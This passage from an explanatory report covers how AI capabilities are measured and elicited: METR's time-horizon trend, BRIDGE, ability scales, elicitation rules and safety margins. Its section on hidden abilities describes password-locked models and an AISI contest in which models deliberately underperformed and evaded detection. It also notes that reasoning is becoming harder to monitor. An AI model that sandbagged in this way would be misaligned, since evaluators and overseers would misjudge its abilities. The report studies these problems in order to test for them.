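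*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much errors in the human times could matter. METR uses only successful attempts, so if two people finish in an hour and two others give up after five hours, the task counts as one hour long. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

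The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every human time were twice as long, every horizon would double and the time between doublings would stay the same. Only errors whose relative size varies with task length would change the trend. Suppose stronger people did the longer tasks, and the "16-hour" tasks would have taken the people who did the one-hour tasks 32 hours. A rise from one hour to 16 would then be five doublings instead of four, and progress would be a quarter faster than it seemed. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

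The analysis itself adds some uncertainty. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, which is small compared with the interval for Opus 4.6. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. When a model solves nearly all the tasks, there are too few failures to estimate its limit.

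### Messy work

METR's tasks are cleaner than most jobs, in which an employee often has to find out what the goal is, negotiate with other people and produce something that no program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they performed substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic checks scored it. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, with less robust data, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

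The November 2026 update included tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues still found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score.

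Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's scale with data from real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The estimates were converted from scores on another index into METR's units, so the conversion may explain part of the gap. If AI improved as fast on messy work as on METR's tasks, with horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 would mean a delay of about five doublings, or 18 months. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If growth stayed that slow, the gap would keep widening.

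This objection refutes the claim that a model with an eight-hour horizon can do any eight-hour job. It is less reassuring about hacking, because an attacker who wants a password or a particular file can usually tell whether the attack has worked.

### The search for other features

If models do much better at some tasks than at others that take humans just as long, some other feature of the tasks might explain why. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* looked for such a feature. The author had GPT-5.4 enter each task's environment and answer about 25 mostly yes-or-no questions, such as whether an agent could easily check its own score, whether the task was similar to those in training, and whether it needed a new idea. The study then took the success rates of four models from late 2025 and early 2026, subtracted the rates predicted from human time, and checked whether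 any of the features explained the difference.

Almost none did. The three features the author had named beforehand as most promising had small effects, one of them in the wrong direction. Only one feature reached statistical significance, and it did so barely and on only one of three measures. That feature was whether an agent could solve the task by combining approaches it already knew.

The author still believes such features exist, and gives good reasons why the study could have missed them. All the tasks were software tasks that a program could score, so they differed little in the respects that people expect to matter. Errors in the human times also end up in the remainder. GPT-5.4's answers may have been wrong, and the author checked only some of them. The result is therefore weak evidence that human time captures everything important. But it does show that a popular explanation, such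 as "models are good at whatever is easy to check", is harder to turn into a prediction than it sounds.

### Estimating difficulty from models' results

BRIDGE avoids the need to time people on every new test. It uses item response theory, a set of statistical methods that examiners developed to estimate pupils' ability and the difficulty of questions together, from a table of right and wrong answers. Liu and colleagues put AI models in the place of the pupils. Their formula has two parameters for each task:

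*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

The model's ability is θ and the task's difficulty is *b*. When they are equal, the chance of success is 50%. The discrimination parameter, *a*, describes how sharply a task separates strong models from weak ones. If a model's ability exceeds the difficulty by 1, it succeeds 88% of the time when *a* is 2, but only 62% of the time when *a* is 0.5. When *a* is 0, success on the task is unrelated to ability.

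The researchers combined results from METR's 170 original tasks with four other tests, covering software repairs, machine-learning competitions, office work and the hacking contests in Cybench. The combined table had results for only 51% of the possible pairings of model and task. The method still works with these gaps because a task that only strong models solve must be fairly hard, regardless of which other models have tried it.

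The abilities and difficulties have no natural unit, so Liu and colleagues used METR's human times as a scale. On METR's tasks, each increase of 1 in difficulty (*b*) went with 2.26 times as much human time. If a task with a difficulty of 0 takes a person ten minutes, we can estimate, without having a person attempt it, that a task with a difficulty of 3 would take 10 × 2.26³, or about 115 minutes.

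To check the method, the researchers predicted times that were already known. For Cybench, 92.3% of the predictions were between half and twice the time of the fastest human team, although the R² was only 0.45. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 estimated the times from descriptions of the tasks. They ranked the tasks about right but consistently overestimated the times. On the software repairs, BRIDGE also matched the human labels better than either model did.

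BRIDGE estimated that the horizon doubles about every six months, close to METR's original estimate of seven. This supports METR's trend, but not independently, because METR supplied the human times and many of the results. Nguyen and Fithian left out the conversion to time and found that the models' estimated abilities, once rescaled, traced almost the same graph as METR's horizons. The graph may therefore be a good measure of general software ability, even where that ability is poorly described in hours.

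BRIDGE still expresses difficulty in human working time, and its conversion from model results to that unit could fail badly outside software. Models often fail to count the zeros in a table correctly, so BRIDGE would rate the task as difficult and estimate that a person needs a long time, when anyone can do it in a few minutes. The conversion assumes that human and model difficulty agree, so it can't be used to find out where they disagree.

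The method is also of little use for tasks that no model has solved. Liu and colleagues left these out of their Cybench analysis because when every model fails a task, the results show that it is hard but not how hard. An evaluator who wants to know which dangerous task models will solve next has to rely on human working times or expert opinion.

### Rating what a task requires

Human time and BRIDGE each reduce difficulty to one number. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, instead rate each question on 18 scales. Eleven cover mental abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding what other people think, and five cover branches of knowledge. Another measures how unusual the question is, and the last measures its volume, or how much work it contains. A separate score measures how hard the answer is to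 guess.

Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or above, with a written description and three example questions for every level. For instance, one child's puzzle is to predict where Sally will look for a marble that somebody moved while she was away. It may rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model used the descriptions to give 16,108 questions a total of 289,944 ratings, and the researchers checked that these agreed with people's ratings.

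Testing a model on these questions shows how its success changes as each demand rises, which yields 18 ability scores. In a simplified example with four scales, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 will probably fail a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low. An average score doesn't explain such failures. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on a well-known mathematics test, but using that average to predict its performance would give the same chance of success on the test's easiest question as on its hardest.

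The researchers trained a program to estimate a model's chance of success from a question's ratings, and compared it with programs that learned directly from the text of the questions. Across 15 language models, the program that used ratings made better predictions, and its advantage was greatest on new tasks and new benchmarks. Evaluators need predictions for new tasks because the dangerous task is usually one that nobody has tested. However, the test questions did not include long tasks for agents, and the models date from early 2025 or before.

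The scales separate factors that human time mixes together. Ten simple additions take a person ten times as long as one but require no more skill at arithmetic, so only the volume rating should rise. The rating for unusual questions could also capture differences people hardly notice, such as that between rot-13 and the rarer cipher that shifts letters by 12.

Human judgement enters through the choice of scales, the level descriptions and the examples. Zhou and colleagues adapted most of the scales from research on human and animal minds, and dropped abilities such as hearing that did not apply to language models. Judging this way is better than asking how hard a question feels, because others can check each rating against the level description. But the scales can omit a demand that people meet without noticing. Counting the r's in "strawberry" would probably rate close to zero on every ability,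 because no scale covers working out which letters a token contains. Researchers learned about this problem from the models' mistakes, and they can add a scale for such a demand once they know about it.

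## What evaluators do to correct for their own sense of difficulty

Evaluators can study models' mistakes to discover task demands that people overlook. Under METR's 2024 guidelines on elicitation, evaluators read every test run in which the agent fell short, write down why, and sort the failures by how easy the cause would be to fix.

| Kind of failure | Example | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|---|
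| Spurious | The agent program cuts off part of the instructions | Fixes the problem and reruns the task, or counts the run as a success |
| Real | The model misunderstands a tricky technical concept | Tries to fix it on practice tasks, but lets failures in the final test stand |
| Trade-off | The model checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Either repairs it in the final test or works on it only in practice |

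A model's bad habit counts as spurious if an attentive non-expert could spot and correct it and the model keeps making the same mistake in the same direction. For example, some models give up on a hard task because they treat its difficulty as proof that it contains an error.

METR's rules count a task as faulty if it is unexpectedly harder for the agent than for the people who tried it, perhaps because those people relied on background information that the agent could not get. The rules also cover agents that choose methods suited to a person, such as doing arithmetic themselves when they could write code.

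Another rule is that evaluators who suspect a model has memorised a solution need specific evidence, such as long word-for-word quotations, before they exclude the task. A higher score than on other tasks is not enough. Otherwise, evaluators could throw out the results that contradict their sense of what is hard.

Evaluators still need judgement to sort real failures from spurious ones. METR's *autonomy evals guide* warns that they will overestimate the model if they treat a real failure as spurious. METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way when it published the guidelines, and called them "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". Reading the runs may also reveal less than it used to, because models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

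### Improving the set-up without fooling oneself

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* covers the usual elicitation techniques and one in which several copies of a model criticise each other. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute would have. Researchers following its checklist establish a baseline, run a pilot study and report techniques that failed as well as those that worked.

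These measures correct for stopping too early because a low score looks plausible. The effect can be very large, as the reruns of InterCode-CTF and Meta's hacking test showed. But trying many set-ups also creates the opposite error, overestimating the model. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on 25 questions, and the model's true success rate is 50% with every prompt. If luck varies independently between prompts, the best one will score nearly 70% on average, and the evaluator will think that prompt has revealed a hidden ability.

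Evaluators can correct for this by choosing the set-up on one group of questions and reporting the score on another. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the international network of government testing institutes, calls failing to separate the two groups one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests exploring with two to five questions, tuning on 70–80% of the questions and keeping the remaining 20–30% for the final test.

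This split makes the final score less precise. A set of 100 questions leaves about 25 for the final test, and a score of 60% on those 25 has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points. With all 100 questions, the margin would be about 10 points. NAAIMES describes its percentages as a rule of thumb, and a very large set needs a smaller share for tuning.

Repeated attempts reduce the influence of chance, but evaluators have to decide how to combine the results. A model that succeeds 20% of the time has an average score of 20% but an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.8^10). The average is the better measure when the model's user is a novice who can't tell a good laboratory plan from a bad one, while the chance of at least one success suits an attacker trying to open a locked file, who will know when it opens. NAAIMES asks evaluators to choose the method that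 fits their purpose and to document it.

A model sometimes scores low because of how a company runs it. Two providers can offer the same model with different limits on how much text it can read, or one may offer a compressed version that performs worse. An evaluator who expected a low score would have little reason to check for this. NAAIMES therefore recommends comparing early results with the developer's figures or other published scores, and investigating any large difference.

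### Testing the methods on models with a known hidden ability

Nobody knows the full ability of an ordinary model, so an evaluator can't tell how much of it a given elicitation method has brought out. To test a method, researchers train a model to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. They know the model's score with the password, so they can check whether the method reaches the same score without it. METR suggests, but does not strictly require, running the whole evaluation procedure on such a model.

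In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues found that further training on a few high-quality examples often fully restored the hidden ability. Training on one task could also restore other abilities they had locked. When they had no worked examples but could score the model's answers, they could often recover the ability by rewarding good answers.

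*The Elicitation Game* made the test harder by hiding the ability in a way that better resists elicitation. Prompting still recovered it on multiple-choice questions, but only further training worked on code-writing tasks. An evaluator who checked a prompting method only on multiple-choice questions would have trusted it too much.

In December 2025, AISI reported on a contest between two teams. One trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed, and the other tried to identify those models. The second team could not do so reliably with any of the ten methods studied. Further training on a single correct example consistently restored the underperforming models to full performance, but it sometimes also improved models that had not been underperforming. A higher score after training therefore does not prove that a model had been deliberately underperforming. This ambiguity matters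 little for a threat assessment, because an attacker with the model's weights could do the same training.

Further training thus brings out abilities that models have but do not use by default. With enough examples, however, it can also teach a new skill; 10,000 examples might teach a model to program, though one is unlikely to. Worked examples are also hardest to obtain for tasks that no person knows how to do, which is where evaluators need them most. And in these experiments, the researchers themselves created the obstacle that kept models from using an ability. An ability that a model does not use for some other reason may be harder or easier to bring out.

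### Finding abilities that nobody thought to test

Better elicitation helps only with the tasks evaluators have chosen. To find other tasks, developers let specialists explore a model freely. OpenAI, for example, recruited more than 50 experts to explore GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023. A specialist who gets a surprising answer can follow it up at once, which a fixed set of questions does not allow. But specialists, too, may skip tasks they consider impossible or trivial.

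Researchers at first paid little attention to models' ability to guess personal details from ordinary writing. Privacy researchers had mostly studied whether models repeat personal data from their training text. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave models comments from 520 Reddit users and asked for details such as each writer's location, age and income. In one illustration, a writer complains about waiting for a "hook turn", an unusual traffic manoeuvre that points to Melbourne.

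GPT-4's first guess matched the researchers' own labels about 85% of the time, and one of its top three guesses matched about 95% of the time. The labels came from people who could search the web, so some labels may be wrong. The model cost roughly a hundredth as much as human labellers and was 240 times as fast.

A patient person could make most of these inferences, so the task is not very hard in the usual sense. The tedium of doing it for thousands of people had protected anonymous writers. An evaluator who looks only for feats beyond human experts will miss dangers that arise when a model makes a dull task easy to do at scale.

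Models can also generate the tasks. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025), Lu, Hu and Clune had one model invent tasks for another, favouring those that differed from earlier ones. This produced thousands of tasks and exposed unexpected successes and failures. The method reduces the influence of the evaluator's taste, but a model that learned from human writing may have picked up human ideas about which tasks are interesting.

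Thousands of tasks also require automated marking, which can be very inaccurate. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI judge with three experts on answers about chemical and biological dangers. On a 100-point scale, the judge rated the harmful content 18.4 points more usable than the experts did. It also rated the models' resistance to misuse 23.8 points higher, an error that makes the models look safer. Its rankings were closer to the experts', with correlations of 0.63 and 0.78, so the researchers use it only to compare models.

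The simplest way to catch a missed ability is to keep the tasks that earlier models failed and run them again on new ones. The set-up should change along with the model, because agents solved almost all the tasks in esoteric programming languages that prompted models had failed. Rerunning every old failure is expensive, but a random sample may be enough. If an evaluator has set aside thousands of tasks as hopeless and a new model fails 60 of them chosen at random, it can probably solve fewer than 5% of the rest under that set-up. Ratings of what each task demands could help spread the sample across different kinds of difficulty.

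### The Frontier Lag audit

Outside the laboratories and testing institutes, researchers seldom rerun old failures, and readers may take a published failure as a fact about current AI. Gringras and Salahshoor measured how much this could mislead readers. They searched OpenAlex, a database of academic work, for papers on language models from January 2022 to April 2026. Of the 112,303 papers they found, 18,574 tested a named model on an applied task in a field such as medicine, law or programming and gave a numerical result. An AI model extracted the details, and the two researchers checked its work against a sample they had coded themselves.

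For each paper it reviewed, one study compared the strongest model tested with the strongest one publicly available at the time of the test. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

| What the audit counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Papers whose strongest model trailed the best available | 82% |
| Median distance behind the best model | 10.45 points |
| Median distance, only papers that state the test date | 3.52 points |
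| Full texts that state when the test took place | 18.4% |
| Full texts on reasoning models that state whether reasoning was on | 21.2% |
| Full texts on models able to use tools that state whether they had any | 5.6% |
| Full texts that state every setting that applies | 1.2% |

A distance of 10.45 points is about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later, larger Claude Opus 4.5. The exact figure depends on the audit's assumption that undated tests took place six months before publication. Assuming a full year would cut the median to 3.83 points. The figure for papers that state a date doesn't depend on this assumption, but those papers may also be more careful in other ways. In every version of the analysis, the typical paper lagged behind.

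The distance grew by about four points a year because companies released better models faster than researchers adopted them. Researchers did move to newer models, and the share of papers whose strongest model was GPT-3.5 or older fell from 9% in 2025 to 5% in early 2026. Both percentages are uncertain because most of these papers identified their model only as "ChatGPT", which the audit counted as GPT-3.5.

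Gringras and Salahshoor also counted papers with three problems at once: the model was at least about a generation behind, the set-up was minimal or poorly reported, and the abstract drew a conclusion about AI in general without comparing the model with people. In fields where a human comparison would be expected, 8.9% of papers had all three.

The audit found no statistically significant difference in strength between the models tested in papers reporting that AI fails and those tested in papers reporting success. The difference was 0.29 points.

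Nobody reran the tests, so the audit does not show that any paper's conclusion is wrong. To illustrate how much the choice of model and set-up could matter, Gringras and Salahshoor started from Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software repairs, and estimated that nine successive downgrades would reduce it to 9.9%. Only three of the nine steps rest on direct measurements on that test, and each of those also changed the model, so the low figure is a rough guess. They propose a 13-item checklist for reporting the model, the date and the settings, which would let readers see which system had failed but would not improve the tests themselves.

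### Safety margins

However well evaluators test a model, someone may later get better performance from it. Developers therefore aim to act when a model reaches a warning level set below the dangerous level. The gap between the two levels is the safety margin, which also has to cover any improvement in the model between tests.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, measured its safety margin in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. The warning level was meant to be one-sixth of the dangerous level, and Anthropic was to test again after every fourfold increase. A model just short of the warning level could therefore grow fourfold before the next test, leaving a margin of only 1.5 times for any ability the first test had missed.

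That margin looks small beside the five- to twentyfold gains that AISI cites for elicitation. The comparison is rough, because a good evaluator has already used many of those techniques and only the ones discovered later reduce the margin. The policy also required new tests every three months to catch such improvements. Still, a single unforeseen technique could have used up the whole margin.

Past surprises are a better basis for choosing a margin than a round number. METR ran its experiment with GPT-4 partly to help with this choice, and its guidelines recommend that a second team later try to beat the original score. Suppose teams did this for five models and the scores rose by 5, 8, 10, 12 and 40 percentage points. A margin equal to the average rise, 15 points, would have been enough for four models but far too small for the fifth. GPT-4o's score on the school-level hacking tasks rose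 by about 62 points, and a margin that wide would put almost every model over the threshold.

Very wide margins restrict even harmless models. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a list of research priorities from an international conference, calls for more precise risk measurement so that developers need smaller margins.

A margin also depends on what a developer may conclude from a failed test. Ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%, even with the same set-up. METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and believe the margin is sufficient. They do not have to rule out that another team could make large gains within a week by trying 100 strategies. The declaration is therefore limited to what competent people found with a stated amount of effort, and cannot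 establish that the model lacks the ability.

When METR tested OpenAI's o1 models in 2024, it could not put a confident upper limit on their abilities in the time it had, because small changes to the agent set-up had raised performance substantially and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. When evaluators can't set such a limit, a developer can give them more time or act as if the model had crossed the relevant capability threshold.

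### The cost of heavy elicitation and whom it represents

Testing many combinations of prompts and tools quickly becomes expensive. Testing five prompts with four sets of tools on 100 tasks, with ten attempts at each, takes 20,000 runs. At a hypothetical $5 a run, that is $100,000, not counting the cost of reading the transcripts. NAAIMES recommends starting with small trial runs, and says it is an open question whether using versions of a test that need less computing power is good practice.

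A score that specialists reach after weeks of work also overstates what most users would get. AISI notes that malicious users differ in elicitation skill, computing resources and the subject knowledge needed to write good prompts and judge the answers. It uses elicitation experiments to estimate what different kinds of attacker could do. An evaluator could report one score for a plain chatbot and another for the best set-up found, and say which attackers each represents.

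The gap between those scores may not last, because people can copy a good set-up, much as Claude Sonnet 4.6 benefited from a ready-made library for Brainfuck. If a skilled person publishes tools for a dangerous task, the specialists' score becomes the better estimate for anyone who can download the tools.
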